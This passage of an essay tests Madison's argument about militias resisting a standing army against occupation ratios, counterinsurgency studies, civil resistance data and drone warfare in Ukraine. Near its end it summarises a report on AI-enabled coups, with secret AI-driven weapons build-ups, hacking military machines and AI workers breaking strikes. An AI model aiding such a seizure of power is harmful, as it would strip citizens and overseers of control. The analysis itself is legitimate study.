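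The law professor David Williams, in *Death to Tyrants*, thinks this effectively abandons the purpose the opinion itself found in the Second Amendment. He points out that the Court accepted that a citizen militia might be needed to oppose an oppressive army "if the constitutional order broke down", but then laid down rules that make the right to resist, in his words, a "functional nullity". Williams says he owns 27 working guns, two of them customised assault rifles, so his complaint does not come from a dislike of weapons. He doubts that many people in power would trust citizens with enough arms to resist a tyrant. He sees good reasons for their caution, because he thinks a war of resistance in a country as divided as the United States would probably become a many-sided civil war.

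The numbers premise fails completely when the larger force's weapons cannot harm the enemy. In Lanchester's equations, a large enough force can make up for weaker weapons as long as each member can do the enemy some harm. If a rifle cannot damage a tank or reach a bomber, then m, the harm each militia member can do, is zero, and multiplying it by half a million or fifty million still gives zero. A few weapons that can destroy a tank would make numbers count again. For today's unorganised militia, which has only rifles and pistols, numbers count only against the parts of an army that a bullet can hurt, such as infantry, truck drivers and tank crews outside their tanks.

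Modern sensors also make it harder for a larger force to use its numbers. Under Lanchester's square law, a side gains an advantage by gathering its whole strength in one place. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, a journal article on the fighting in Ukraine, argues that soldiers now have to stay dispersed until they have suppressed the enemy's cheap drones, because a large group comes under attack long before it can shoot at anyone. He thinks concentration still helps, but only in the short time when troops are taking or defending a position. Davis also draws on Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer who studied missile battles and found that a weaker fleet can destroy a stronger one if its first salvo gets through unanswered. A militia that assembled in the open would give a modern army the chance to fire such a salvo.

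A larger force of citizens can therefore be expected to beat a smaller army in open battle only if the two have similar weapons, the citizens can concentrate their numbers, and they stay to fight. Madison's Americans clearly met the first condition and might have met the others. Modern Americans with only their own guns do not meet the first, and they would be unwise to seek open battle. After Camden, some of South Carolina's militia leaders stopped seeking open battle with the British. They raided supply lines and small posts instead, and the British had to spread their soldiers across the state to guard them.

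## Controlling a hostile population

The British won battles in South Carolina in 1780 and 1781 but lost control of the state. After taking Charleston and routing the Americans at Camden, they had roughly 8,000 soldiers to hold South Carolina and Georgia, which together had about 236,000 people. Nathanael Greene, who took command of the American regulars in the South in December 1780, never won a clear victory over the main British army there. Meanwhile, militia bands helped capture one small fort after another and took revenge on neighbours who had sided with the king. By the end of 1781 the British held little beyond Charleston and Savannah.

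Madison doubted that regulars could ever conquer the militia, and his claim is strongest if conquering includes governing afterwards. A government that has beaten the militia in the field still has to collect taxes, enforce its laws and protect the people who obey it, in every county, every day. Lanchester's laws relate the number of troops an army needs to the size of the force it meets in battle, but the number needed to govern a resisting population depends much more on how many people the government has to watch.

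### How many soldiers it takes

The occupation ratio is the number of soldiers and police that a government needs for every thousand inhabitants to control them. The best-known estimates come from James Quinlivan, an analyst at RAND, an American research organisation that works largely for the armed forces. In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (1995), he argued that the number of soldiers needed depends very little on the number of guerrillas. Soldiers have to guard people against the guerrillas and stop people from helping them, and that work grows with the population even if the guerrillas are few.

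He calculated the ratio for several operations. The table adds Madison's army and the present American forces for comparison.

| | Security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|
| UN force in Cambodia, early 1990s | 2.2 |
| American zone of Germany, after the change to police-style occupation | 2.2 |
| Ordinary policing in the United States, 1993 | 2.3 |
| American active forces today, if all were at home | 3.8 |
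| Indian Punjab, early 1990s | 5.7 |
| American intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 |
| Madison's federal army at its largest | 10 |
| Malaya, 1952 | about 20 |
| Northern Ireland | about 20 |

The low figures come from places where people mostly obeyed or where the force attempted little. The Germans had surrendered, and the UN had no presence in Cambodia outside the large towns. In Punjab, the Indian government still needed about 115,000 people to fight Sikh militants, even though it used methods that human rights groups condemned, including disappearances and summary executions.

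Quinlivan called these cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and did not set 20 per thousand as a requirement in 1995. He came much closer in *Burden of Victory* (2003), writing that successful strategies for controlling a population had required 20 per thousand or more, about ten times the level of ordinary policing. Belton quotes the article at length in *Three Not-So-Easy Pieces, Cont'd* (2003). Quinlivan also added the cases of Bosnia and Kosovo, where international forces had started at slightly above 20 per thousand. For Iraq, with nearly 25 million people, the standard implied 500,000 foreign troops, more than three times the number then in the country. In 2006 the American army's counterinsurgency manual gave 20 per thousand as the usual minimum.

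The evidence for the exact figure of 20 per thousand was thin. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016) reports that Quinlivan based his conclusions on only 13 cases. McGrath's *Troop Density* analysed seven operations and found that the figure rested on questionable assumptions. In 2011 the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tested it on 171 campaigns since the First World War and found no sign that a government's chances jump once it passes that level. Denser forces did modestly better. Woodford's *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2016) reports that recent studies generally agree that more troops help.

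It is also more plausible that the chance of success rises gradually with troop numbers than that it jumps at a threshold. In one regression, a government has an even chance of success with 16 troops per thousand inhabitants and a 75 per cent chance with 40. Such estimates may understate how much troops help, since governments tend to send more of them to wars that are going badly. Success can also have several causes. At the height of the American "surge" in Iraq in 2007, American, allied and Iraqi forces together reached about 20 per thousand and violence fell, but many Sunni tribes had changed sides at about the same time.

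The British in South Carolina and Georgia had about 34 soldiers for every thousand people and still failed to control the population. Quinlivan's reasoning applies to conflicts in which the rebels have not yet put large regular units in the field, and Greene had such units. His small army kept the British from spreading out to protect their supporters. The states in Madison's scenario would gain a similar advantage if they could keep even a modest army together.

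### Madison's army as an occupier

At 20 soldiers per thousand people, controlling a population of three million in 1788 would have taken 60,000 men, twice Madison's higher figure for the largest possible army. For the 3.9 million people counted in the 1790 census, it would have taken about 78,000, and his limit would have been about 39,000. The limit is always half the requirement, because one soldier for every hundred people is ten for every thousand. Madison's limit therefore supports his argument more strongly for occupation than for battle. Regulars only a few times as effective as militiamen might have beaten the states one at a time, but as Hamilton pointed out, they would have had to leave each state to attack the next.

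The argument is weaker if the government can temporarily exceed the ceiling on the size of its army. An army of sixty thousand would have been 2 per cent of the American population, and France put 2.7 per cent of its people under arms in 1794. But a government at war with its own citizens has to raise the extra men from the people it is trying to control.

The United States has about 340 million people, so a ratio of 20 security personnel per thousand residents would require 6.8 million. The active forces have about 1.3 million. Adding the National Guard, the other reserves and all state and local police would bring the total to roughly 2.8 million, or about 8 per thousand, if all of them obeyed the federal government. The country had almost 9 per cent of its people in uniform in 1945, so it could physically raise a force of 2 per cent, but it would probably need conscription, and many conscripts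 would come from hostile families.

Both calculations assume that everybody is hostile. If only a third of Americans were, and they lived in separate areas, the requirement would fall to about 2.3 million soldiers, and the rest of the country could supply the recruits. A government might also try to hold only the most important places. Washington, D.C., has about 700,000 residents, so 20 soldiers per thousand comes to 14,000, close to Gibbon's figure for the Praetorian Guard. Quinlivan thought that a force intervening in a foreign country had to control the capital quickly or lose its credibility. Holding the capital does not make a distant state pay its taxes, but it may persuade officials there that resistance is hopeless.

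The two operations with the highest ratios, Malaya and Northern Ireland, also depended on local recruits. Of the 111,000 full-time security personnel in Malaya, about 71,000 were police and special constables, mostly from Malaya itself, and a part-time Home Guard of 210,000 supported them. The British could recruit so many because the communist guerrillas drew most of their support from the country's Chinese minority. Quinlivan thought sending 500,000 foreign troops to Iraq was clearly infeasible and urged the rapid creation of Iraqi forces. If the people were divided, a federal army could recruit constables from citizens who disliked the rebels, but it would have nobody to recruit if they were united, as Madison assumed. His assumption about the people's allegiance therefore matters as much to the occupation ratio as it does to the battle.

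Using brute force does not greatly reduce the number of soldiers needed. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* concludes that protecting and coercing a population takes a denser force than going after the enemy's fighters. It finds that armies sent abroad needed more troops when they relied on coercion than when they tried to win people over. Long occupations increase the demand for soldiers. Quinlivan calculated that soldiers on six-month tours get only a year between them if a third of the force is always deployed. James Dobbins, another RAND analyst whom Belton quotes, found that no American attempt to build a democratic nation after a war succeeded in less than seven years.

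### Why armoured armies did worse

Evidence from most of the twentieth century suggests that machines did not let smaller armies control hostile populations. Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, compiled 286 insurgencies that ended between 1800 and 2005, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths and rebels who relied mainly on guerrilla warfare. Great powers defeated the rebels in 81 per cent of these wars before the First World War and in 40 per cent afterwards. The success rate of other states fell from 80 per cent to 33 per cent.

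The early figures count against Madison because they suggest that armies close to his own time usually defeated guerrillas. But many of those wars were colonial conquests of peoples with worse weapons and no outside help, so they are a poor guide to the American states. The Revolution is an imperfect guide too, because the Americans were resisting an army from overseas and had French help. Lyall and Wilson found that from 1918 onwards, foreign occupiers were much less likely to win than governments fighting at home, and that rebels did far better with foreign aid and a refuge across a border. States resisting their own federal government would not be fighting a foreign occupier, and they might not have foreign aid.

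Lyall and Wilson blamed much of the decline on mechanisation, the replacement of foot soldiers with tanks, trucks and aircraft. Nineteenth-century armies bought, requisitioned or stole their food where they were fighting, so their soldiers constantly dealt with local people and learned who held power, who hated whom and who might inform. A mechanised army brings its fuel and spare parts from home, lives on large bases and drives past the inhabitants, so it suffers from what Lyall and Wilson called "information starvation". It does not know who the guerrillas are, so it punishes the innocent along with the guilty, and some of the innocent join the rebels for protection.

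To test the idea, they divided the number of soldiers in each country's armed forces by the number of armoured vehicles, and allowed for wealth, terrain, foreign aid to the rebels and other differences. After 1917, moving from the least to the most mechanised quarter of armies cut a government's expected chance of winning by about half, though the margin of error ran from 7 to 89 per cent. The pattern also held when they compared wars within the same decade. After 1945, governments that used more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, while the others won 41 of 103.

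One study compared two American divisions that occupied neighbouring parts of northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division had one armoured vehicle for every ten soldiers, while the 101st Airborne had one light vehicle for every 68.

| | 101st Airborne | 4th Infantry Division |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 20,000 | 17,000, in a task force of 35,000 |
| Inhabitants | 6.4 million | 3.4 million |
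| Soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants | 3 | 10, counting the task force |
| Patrols per day | 200 to 250, mostly on foot | 169, mostly in vehicles |

The task force had three times as many soldiers per inhabitant as the 101st, but it patrolled less and learned less about the people around it. An officer of the 101st told Lyall and Wilson that eye contact and handshakes were impossible at 20 or 30 miles an hour. They judged the task force a relative failure and the 101st a relative success, the opposite of what troop numbers alone would suggest.

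The comparison has weaknesses, and Lyall and Wilson present it as only suggestive. The 4th Infantry Division faced harder politics, since its area included Saddam Hussein's home town of Tikrit. The 101st had about 70,000 Kurdish fighters in its area, most of them friendly to the Americans, and including them would raise its ratio to about 14 per thousand. Wilson had been chief of plans for the 101st. The 101st's success also did not last. A much smaller force replaced it early in 2004, and that November insurgents drove most police from their stations in Mosul, the area's largest city.

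Later work also casts doubt on how far the decline went. In *Counterinsurgency Wars do succeed*, Enterline and Magagnoli judged 66 campaigns by foreign powers only on whether those powers won militarily. The success rate fell from 72 per cent before 1946 to 48 per cent afterwards, a smaller drop than Lyall and Wilson found. Lyall and Wilson counted compromises as failures, which lowers their modern figures.

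The measure of mechanisation is crude as well. It covers a country's entire armed forces in the year before the war, so the 101st and the 4th Infantry Division would have the same score. Governments may also send helicopters to wars they are already losing. In 2006 an American armoured brigade moved into the Iraqi city of Ramadi with its tanks, set up small outposts among the houses and allied with the tribal leaders. Attacks fell sharply within a year. So vehicles may do little harm if the soldiers get out of them and stay, though that still takes many soldiers.

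### Refusing instead of fighting

Governing depends on information and obedience, and people can withhold both without weapons. Madison listed this refusal to cooperate as a remedy before he discussed the militia. Resistance movements in the two centuries since then offer some evidence of how well it works.

The political scientist Erica Chenoweth and the civil resistance specialist Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 in an article and their 2011 book *Why Civil Resistance Works*. Each campaign had at least 1,000 participants and tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. They classified each by its main method and counted it as a full success only if it achieved its stated aim and had clearly contributed to the result. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent.

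Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan attributed the greater success of nonviolent campaigns mainly to participation. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 members, four times as many as the average violent one, because old people, parents and anybody unwilling to kill could join a strike or a boycott. Large campaigns also included people with ties to the officials, businesses and security forces whose loyalty a government needs.

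Critics have pointed out that many campaigns classed as nonviolent included riots or had armed groups alongside them. People may also choose peaceful methods where the government is already weak or reluctant to shoot, although Chenoweth and Stephan tried to control for this using measures of each government's strength and type. The data exclude movements that a government crushed before they reached 1,000 people. The results are least encouraging for cases that resemble secession, where the few nonviolent campaigns all failed and violent ones seldom succeeded.

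Success rates have fallen since then. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that under 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded, down from about 65 per cent in the 1990s. Violent campaigns had fared even worse, at 8 per cent. She thought governments had learned to divide and outlast protesters. The campaigns had also become smaller, drawing an average of 1.3 per cent of the population at their peak, compared with 2.7 per cent in the 1990s, and they relied more on street marches and less on strikes. After the coup in Myanmar in 2021, huge numbers of civil servants, doctors and railway workers stopped work, but the generals stayed in power and the country slid into civil war. In Bangladesh in 2024, student-led protests drove the prime minister from office within weeks, even though the security forces had killed hundreds of people.

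These findings suggest that the power of Madison's half million may come less from their muskets than from the taxes, labour and information they can withhold. If so, the women, old men and enslaved people he left out count as well. Refusal has limits, because it hurts the people who refuse. In 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main coal district, to collect unpaid war reparations. German miners and railwaymen would not work for them, and the occupiers had to bring in thousands of their own railwaymen to run the trains. But the German government paid the strikers by printing money, which helped to destroy its currency, and the government ended the resistance after eight months.

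### What an occupier needs people for

An army controlling a hostile population uses people for five main kinds of work. An automated force would have to use machines for each kind or go without it.

1. Patrolling. Soldiers have to be present often enough that residents expect to see them again, and on foot if they want anybody to talk. A tank needs a crew of four, and when soldiers leave their vehicles, some have to stay behind to protect them.
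2. Identification. Somebody has to tell rebels from their neighbours. In Iraq this meant learning the local shopkeepers, sheikhs and imams, working with Iraqi police who knew the language, and taking calls on an anonymous telephone line.
3. Guarding. Roads, railways, power stations, officials and informers all need protection, day and night. One post that is never empty takes 168 hours of work a week, which is more than four people working 40 hours each. Residents who think the government cannot protect them will not risk helping it.
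4. Administration. A government needs police, judges, tax collectors, clerks and teachers, and usually relies on local people for nearly all of them. RAND compared nine countries, including Iraq, Afghanistan and Kosovo, where outsiders had tried to rebuild police forces and courts after a conflict. Such staff can refuse. In 1942 most of Norway's teachers would not join a Nazi teachers' organisation, and the government arrested about a thousand of them and sent hundreds to forced labour in the Arctic before it abandoned the plan.
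5. Supply. Drivers, mechanics, cooks and medics keep the others working. Quinlivan noted that the poorer the local facilities, the more of these people an army needs. Their convoys are also among the easiest targets for a rebel with a rifle.

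## An army limited by machines instead of men

Madison assumed that a country could spare only a limited share of its people for military work. Each soldier took a worker out of the economy, whereas a machine takes up only the labour of the people who build and maintain it. The size of an automated force depends instead on money, factory output, chips, energy, and software good enough to run the machines with little supervision.

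In the earlier rough illustration of a farming country, a hundred people could spare three people's worth of output for the army, and each soldier used up 3.1 people's worth. Suppose instead that building and running one machine for a year takes half as much output as keeping one civilian. The same surplus would then support six machines per hundred people, six times Madison's limit. Population would still matter, because people produce the surplus and pay the taxes, but it would matter much less if machines also did most of the work on farms and in factories.

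### Madison's sum with machines

If each of Madison's 30,000 soldiers directed 17 machines, the army would have 510,000 machines, slightly more than his half a million militiamen. If each machine were also worth one militiaman in a fight, the battle would be about even under either of Lanchester's laws. The table shows how few people the army would need if each could direct more machines.

| Machines directed by each person | People needed to match 500,000 militiamen | Share of a population of 3 million |
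|---|---|---|
| None | 500,000 | 17% |
| 17 | about 29,400 | 1% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.02% |

The table leaves out the people who repair, charge, load and move the machines. If one person could support ten machines, half a million machines would need 50,000 support staff, however few operators there were. That is 1.7 per cent of three million, well over Madison's ceiling. In 2011 the US Air Force estimated that keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took 168 people, more than a crewed fighter needed. Small machines need far fewer, but the ceiling still applies unless the army automates maintenance as well as steering.

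A rich government could probably afford an army of robots, though no robot can yet do a soldier's job. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought on how a small group might use AI to seize power, cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to own and run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. Half a million robots working day and night would cost about $79 billion a year at the higher rate and about $4 billion at the lower. The higher sum is about 5 per cent of the $1.45 trillion or so that the administration requested for defence in 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026).

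Energy would be a smaller problem. If each robot drew half a kilowatt, half a million robots would need 250 megawatts, about a quarter of the output of a large nuclear reactor. Getting charged batteries to them in hostile country would be harder than generating the power. Chips are more likely to run short, because a few factories, mostly in Taiwan, make most of the world's advanced processors.

### Why an attack drone is ammunition

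Governments now count drones by the hundred thousand. Most are one-way attack drones, small aircraft that carry a bomb into a target and explode. In a comparison with the militia, these drones should be counted as ammunition rather than as soldiers. A soldier in Lanchester's equations keeps shooting until the enemy hits him, while a one-way drone strikes at most once. The crew that launches the drone corresponds to the soldier because it can launch another.

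The war in Ukraine has shown how quickly an army uses up these drones. In his May 2026 essay *All Non-Drone Militaries Are Obsolete*, the American economics writer Noah Smith estimated that Ukraine uses around 60,000 first-person-view (FPV) drones a day, which pilots steer by watching video from a camera on the aircraft. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported about 200,000 verified drone strikes for June in *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026), which would mean about nine drones per strike. Smith's figure may be too high, since it implies 22 million drones a year, and a Ukrainian manufacturer he interviewed put total output in 2025 at 4 million. At that rate of production, there would have been fewer than two drones per strike. The true number is probably in between.

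The number of machines a government can keep in the field is roughly its yearly output multiplied by their average life in years. Factories that make 250,000 reusable robots a year, each lasting two years, sustain a force of half a million. Factories that make 4 million one-way drones a year, which crews fly within a week of delivery, leave about 77,000 on hand at any time. Bomber drones that return to base and armed ground robots are closer to soldiers, so they are the machines to count in Madison's calculation.

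### The gun and the power of ordinary people

Noah Smith's Quartz essay on armed machines, *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, probably dates from early 2014, long before the full-scale war in Ukraine. Smith later dated it to 2013, but his blog carried a version, *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power*, on 11 March 2014, and First Things' *The New Gunpowder* (2014) discussed his argument six days later.

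For centuries, Smith argued, mounted warriors who had trained all their lives dominated warfare. Then the gun let a farmer with two weeks' training kill one of them. To win wars, rulers now had to motivate many ordinary people instead of keeping a few warrior-noblemen loyal. Guns stayed cheap and easy to use even after armies acquired tanks and bombers, so guerrillas could still make a war too expensive for a rich country to continue. Smith called this period the "Age of the Gun" and thought it was also the age of "People Power". Even Stalin and Mao, in his view, had to win over enough people to hold power, and their regimes eventually softened.

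He predicted that once an autonomous drone army costs less than infantry at any scale, the few who own the machines will be able to do whatever they want to everybody else. He wrote that a tyranny that relied on robots would survive any change in public opinion. He feared a class of "Robot Lords" who would refuse to pay taxes to support people put out of work by automation, and he compared them to governments that live on oil money and spend heavily on preventing revolt.

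The claim that guns brought people the vote is the weakest part of this argument. Guns were common in European armies by the sixteenth century, but most European men could not vote until the nineteenth or twentieth. In between, drilled musketeers served kings well in the standing armies that Trenchard and Brutus feared. Lyall and Wilson's figures also show that guerrillas usually lost before the First World War, even though guns had long been cheap. Madison gave more weight to state governments and militia officers than to private weapons, which fits this record better. But Smith's prediction doesn't depend on the history. If machines can replace soldiers, a ruler can do without the soldiers' consent.

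In 2025, in *The future of war is the future of society*, on his blog Noahpinion, Smith claimed that the war in Ukraine had "utterly vindicated" him. He conceded that people still piloted the drones, that jamming could cut a pilot's link to the drone, and that the supply of skilled pilots limited how many drones could fly at once. He expected AI to remove these limits. He quoted his old military predictions at length but left out his political argument about the Robot Lords. Instead, he wrote about how whole countries would have to reorganise, as gunpowder had once pushed states to build better tax systems. He wanted to preserve liberal democracy through the change but did not explain how.

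In *Is democracy a fad?*, Ben Garfinkel (2021) used economics to raise a similar worry. States have existed for about five thousand years and democracy has been common for only about two hundred, so nobody should assume it will last. He drew on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory that elites accept democracy when they have less to fear from what voters want and more to fear from revolt. Industrialisation reduced the first fear and increased the second. A factory is harder to seize and divide than a landed estate, and factory owners gain from an educated workforce. Workers crowded into cities and men in mass armies could also threaten the government more easily.

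Garfinkel thought that widespread automation would reverse this. If machines did the work, strikes and resistance to conscription would lose their force, and the government could suppress protests with few people. Most people might live on welfare payments, so the rich would have more to lose from letting them vote. He compared the period between industrialisation and full automation to a little valley where democracy could grow. He added that such theories are very hard to confirm and leave out culture.

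The danger Smith describes arises when machines replace soldiers, while the one Garfinkel describes depends on machines replacing nearly all workers, which could happen much later. Until then, people whom a government no longer needs as soldiers could still refuse to run its railways and hospitals. Democracy has also survived in some countries where rulers came to depend less on the people. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, and the United States has held elections throughout the half century since it ended conscription. Institutions may outlive the conditions that produced them, though neither country has faced anything like the change Garfinkel describes.

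### People and drones in Ukraine

Ukraine offers the best evidence of how far machines have replaced soldiers. Osborne, in *Ukraine Uses 80% Drones For Russian Target Strikes*, puts drones' share of strikes in 2025 at 80 per cent, and the defence ministry put it at about 90 per cent in mid-2026. Verified drone strikes almost doubled between January and June of that year. These are the Ukrainian military's own counts, and its units have some reason to count generously because they earn points for each verified strike, which they can exchange for equipment.

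Ukraine has a separate military branch for drones, the Unmanned Systems Forces. According to ArmyInform's *Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces* (2026), it makes up 3 per cent of the country's military personnel. In a year it flew 1.65 million missions, hit more than 350,000 targets and put more than 100,000 Russian soldiers out of action. If Ukraine has nearly 900,000 people in its armed forces, as its leaders have said, 3 per cent is about 27,000, roughly the size of the army Madison imagined. Each member would have put about four Russian soldiers out of action in a year, while each of Madison's regulars would have faced 17 militiamen.

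But the branch does not fight alone. In July 2025 it accounted for 36 per cent of all the targets Ukraine hit, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone forces aim to reach 5% of total military*. In December of that year it killed or wounded about 13,000 of the 35,000 Russian soldiers hit by drones, according to Kabachynskyi (2026), *Ukraine's drone strikes hit up to 100,000 Russian troops in late 2025*. Crews in ordinary brigades and other services hit the rest. The 3 per cent figure also leaves out the infantry who hold the line and the workers who make the drones.

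The branch seems to have grown mainly by adding people. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's drone forces claim 168,000 targets hit, $20 billion in damage* (2026), it claimed to have hit about 168,000 targets in its first seven months, when it had 2.2 per cent of the personnel. It claimed about 182,000 more in the next five months, and its share of personnel rose to 3 per cent. Its monthly tally rose by about half and its share of personnel by about a third, so output per person rose by only around a tenth. The two counts may not cover exactly the same units, but there is no sign in them that each person was directing many more machines.

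Russia's plans also suggest that drones have not freed its army from the limit on manpower. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, citing intelligence data, said in April 2026 that Russia had 101,000 people in its drone forces and wanted 165,500 by the end of the year, an increase of 64,500 (Kyiv Independent's *Russia plans to increase its Unmanned Systems Forces to 165,500* (2026)). By early May the force had already reached 114,000, according to the Ukrainian drone commander Robert Brovdi, quoted in Buderatskyi and Protz's *Russia plans to expand UAV units to a force of 168,000 troops* (2026).

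Still, a small crew can now do a great deal of damage. Brovdi's target is for each strike crew to kill or wound ten enemy soldiers a month. In March and April 2026, drones caused more than 33,000 Russian casualties a month, which would take about 3,300 crews at that rate. The essay DeLong reposted describes a NATO exercise in Estonia in May 2025, in which about ten Ukrainians played the enemy against a battle group of several thousand. In half a day they "destroyed" 17 armoured vehicles and made 30 other strikes. Nobody fired real weapons, and the NATO troops had not hidden their tents or vehicles, so a prepared opponent would have done better.

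Machines have also not yet replaced the soldiers who hold ground. In Smith's account, Ukrainian infantry hide in dugouts for months, alone or in tiny groups, because somebody has to be there. The military analyst Michael Kofman, whom Noahpinion quotes, says very few infantry are at the front and drone operators and supply troops make up a growing share of casualties. Most Ukrainian units now have a platoon, company or battalion of ground robots. Kofman thinks these hold considerable promise, but they demand more skill and training. Fog, wind and rain still keep many drones from flying.

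### Remote control and autonomy

Flying a drone by remote control takes at least one person, and often several, for each aircraft. Drones with terminal guidance steer themselves for the last part of the flight. Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026) describes one from the American company Neros that flies itself to a target its operator has selected. Fewer drones miss because the guidance still works if jamming cuts the link near the target, but somebody still has to launch each one and choose what it hits.

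A fully autonomous machine would also find and select its target. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes autonomy software for Ukrainian drones, described such a system to Smith. A soldier marks an area on a smartphone, and the drone flies there, looks for the enemy, bombs them and returns with a video of the damage. Azhnyuk was describing his own industry's products, and he gave no figures for how often they work. Smith wrote in the same essay that AI could not yet direct large numbers of drones together.

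In November 2021 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the last trial of a programme on swarms, in which one person supervised more than 100 small aircraft and ground vehicles in a mock town in Kentucky. The vehicles only simulated attacks, and other people had to set them out and change their batteries. Results in combat have been more modest. In 2025 a Ukrainian unit using software from the company Swarmer needed three people instead of nine for an attack with three drones. That is still only one machine per person, well short of the 17 that Madison's sum requires.

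### What the United States is buying

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance programme began in December 2025 to buy cheap one-way attack drones. It plans to spend $1 billion on about 340,000 small drones over two years, or slightly under $3,000 each, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. At Smith's figure for daily use in Ukraine, the whole purchase would last less than six days. Ukraine took about a month to make that many FPV drones in 2025.

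Companies compete in trials that the Pentagon calls Gauntlets, and the best performers get the largest orders. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that the Pentagon ordered about 30,000 drones after the first trial and plans to order about 60,000 after the second. In the first, only 24 per cent of the drones reached 10 kilometres. Within about half a year, all 11 models in the long-distance test reached 15 kilometres. The Pentagon then held a trial for reusable bomber drones in November 2026, in which six of the eight competitors were Ukrainian. One company built its prototype in two and a half weeks, according to Shephard Media's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond* (2026).

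The larger sums are still requests. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Military Times, 2026) breaks down the $53.6 billion for drones and related systems in the 2027 budget proposal. Less than a third of it, $16.9 billion, would buy unmanned systems. The rest would go to defending against drones ($14.4 billion), moving supplies under attack ($13.5 billion), machines that work together ($4.5 billion), and institutional systems and personnel ($4.3 billion). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has also asked for roughly $50 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority. It is unclear how much the two requests overlap.

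Money limits what even the richest military in the world can buy. Congress had not approved the reconciliation money by mid-October 2026. The House had proposed only $60 billion in defence spending through that procedure, mostly for munitions and the costs of current conflicts, compared with the $350 billion the administration wanted (MeriTalk, *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026)). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June that without new money the department would have to decide how many expensive weapons to give up to buy cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (2026)).

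The supply of machines has limited Ukraine too. Arhirova (2026), in *Ukraine's drone chief says push to cripple Russia in Crimea*, quotes Brovdi as saying that his forces had 14 per cent of what they needed for their campaign against Russian bases in Crimea. He blamed slow payments from allies and thought Ukraine's factories could make enough drones.

### The occupier's work

If a machine could do everything a soldier does, a government could easily meet the occupation ratio of 20 troops for every thousand inhabitants. The United States has 1.3 million people on active duty and would need 5.5 million more, or about four machines for each service member. Today's machines do only parts of the five jobs.

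Drones can stop movement better than they can patrol. A Ukrainian serviceman said that Russian drones hit two or three vehicles a day on one highway near Pokrovsk, so soldiers had to bring up supplies on foot, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations Are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction*. In Kherson, which the Russian army abandoned in November 2022, Russian drone crews across the river have hunted civilians in the streets, and a United Nations inquiry found that the killings were crimes against humanity. The drones can frighten people into staying indoors, but Ukraine still governs the city, and the Russian crews cannot collect taxes there or make its officials obey.

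Machines have changed identification more than any other part of the work. Cameras that recognise faces and number plates, records of where each phone has been, and software that searches millions of messages could relieve some of the "information starvation" that Lyall and Wilson found in mechanised armies. In the Chinese region of Xinjiang, the police combined such data in a system that picked out people for investigation. But the government also advertised about 90,000 police and security posts there in a single year and sent officials to stay in people's homes. The technology let the state watch more people more closely, and the state hired more people to act on what it learned. Rebels can leave their phones behind and cover their faces, though not carrying a phone may itself attract attention.

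Guarding suits machines well. One person watching cameras with automatic alarms can cover many gates, though a person or machine still has to respond when an alarm goes off. Ukraine also uses drones to protect its cities and bases, and its drone branch shot down more than 7,600 attacking drones and decoys in a year.

Governments already use software to assess taxes, pay benefits and block bank accounts, work that once took many clerks. *AI-Enabled Coups* suggests that AI workers might make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective. That would remove the remedy that Madison listed before the militia, but it would require AI far more capable than any today, as well as robots for the physical work. A government could replace Norway's striking teachers with software more easily than it could replace the miners and railwaymen of the Ruhr.

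Ukraine already uses ground robots to carry supplies to forward positions and bring back the wounded. Automating this work would deprive an insurgency of one of its easiest targets. However, convoys would still have to bring the robots batteries and spare parts.

### How much warning citizens would have

Madison counted on a slow build-up that the people would notice, but an automated force could grow faster. The 2027 budget request would raise the funds of one small Pentagon office for autonomous weapons from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion in a single year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). That is a 240-fold increase, whereas the army of 1787 would have had to grow 43-fold to reach 30,000 men. Part of the increase comes from bringing existing drone programmes under that office, as Task & Purpose explains.

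The increase is also public, and newspapers reported it the day it appeared. Small purchases would be easier to miss. Half a million one-way drones at $3,000 each would cost $1.5 billion, about 0.1 per cent of the defence request, and would fit in warehouses. The government could not have hidden Madison's army of 30,000 soldiers, because they would have had families and needed food every day.

*AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a build-up might stay secret if AI systems designed and developed autonomous weapons quickly, without employees who could warn the public. A plotter might also skip the build-up and hack into the military's existing machines to take them over. The report points out that a few battalions have been enough for some past coups when they could stop other forces from intervening, much like Gibbon's guards in Rome. The report assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts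 in weapons development and hacking. Many researchers expect such AI within ten years, but others doubt it.

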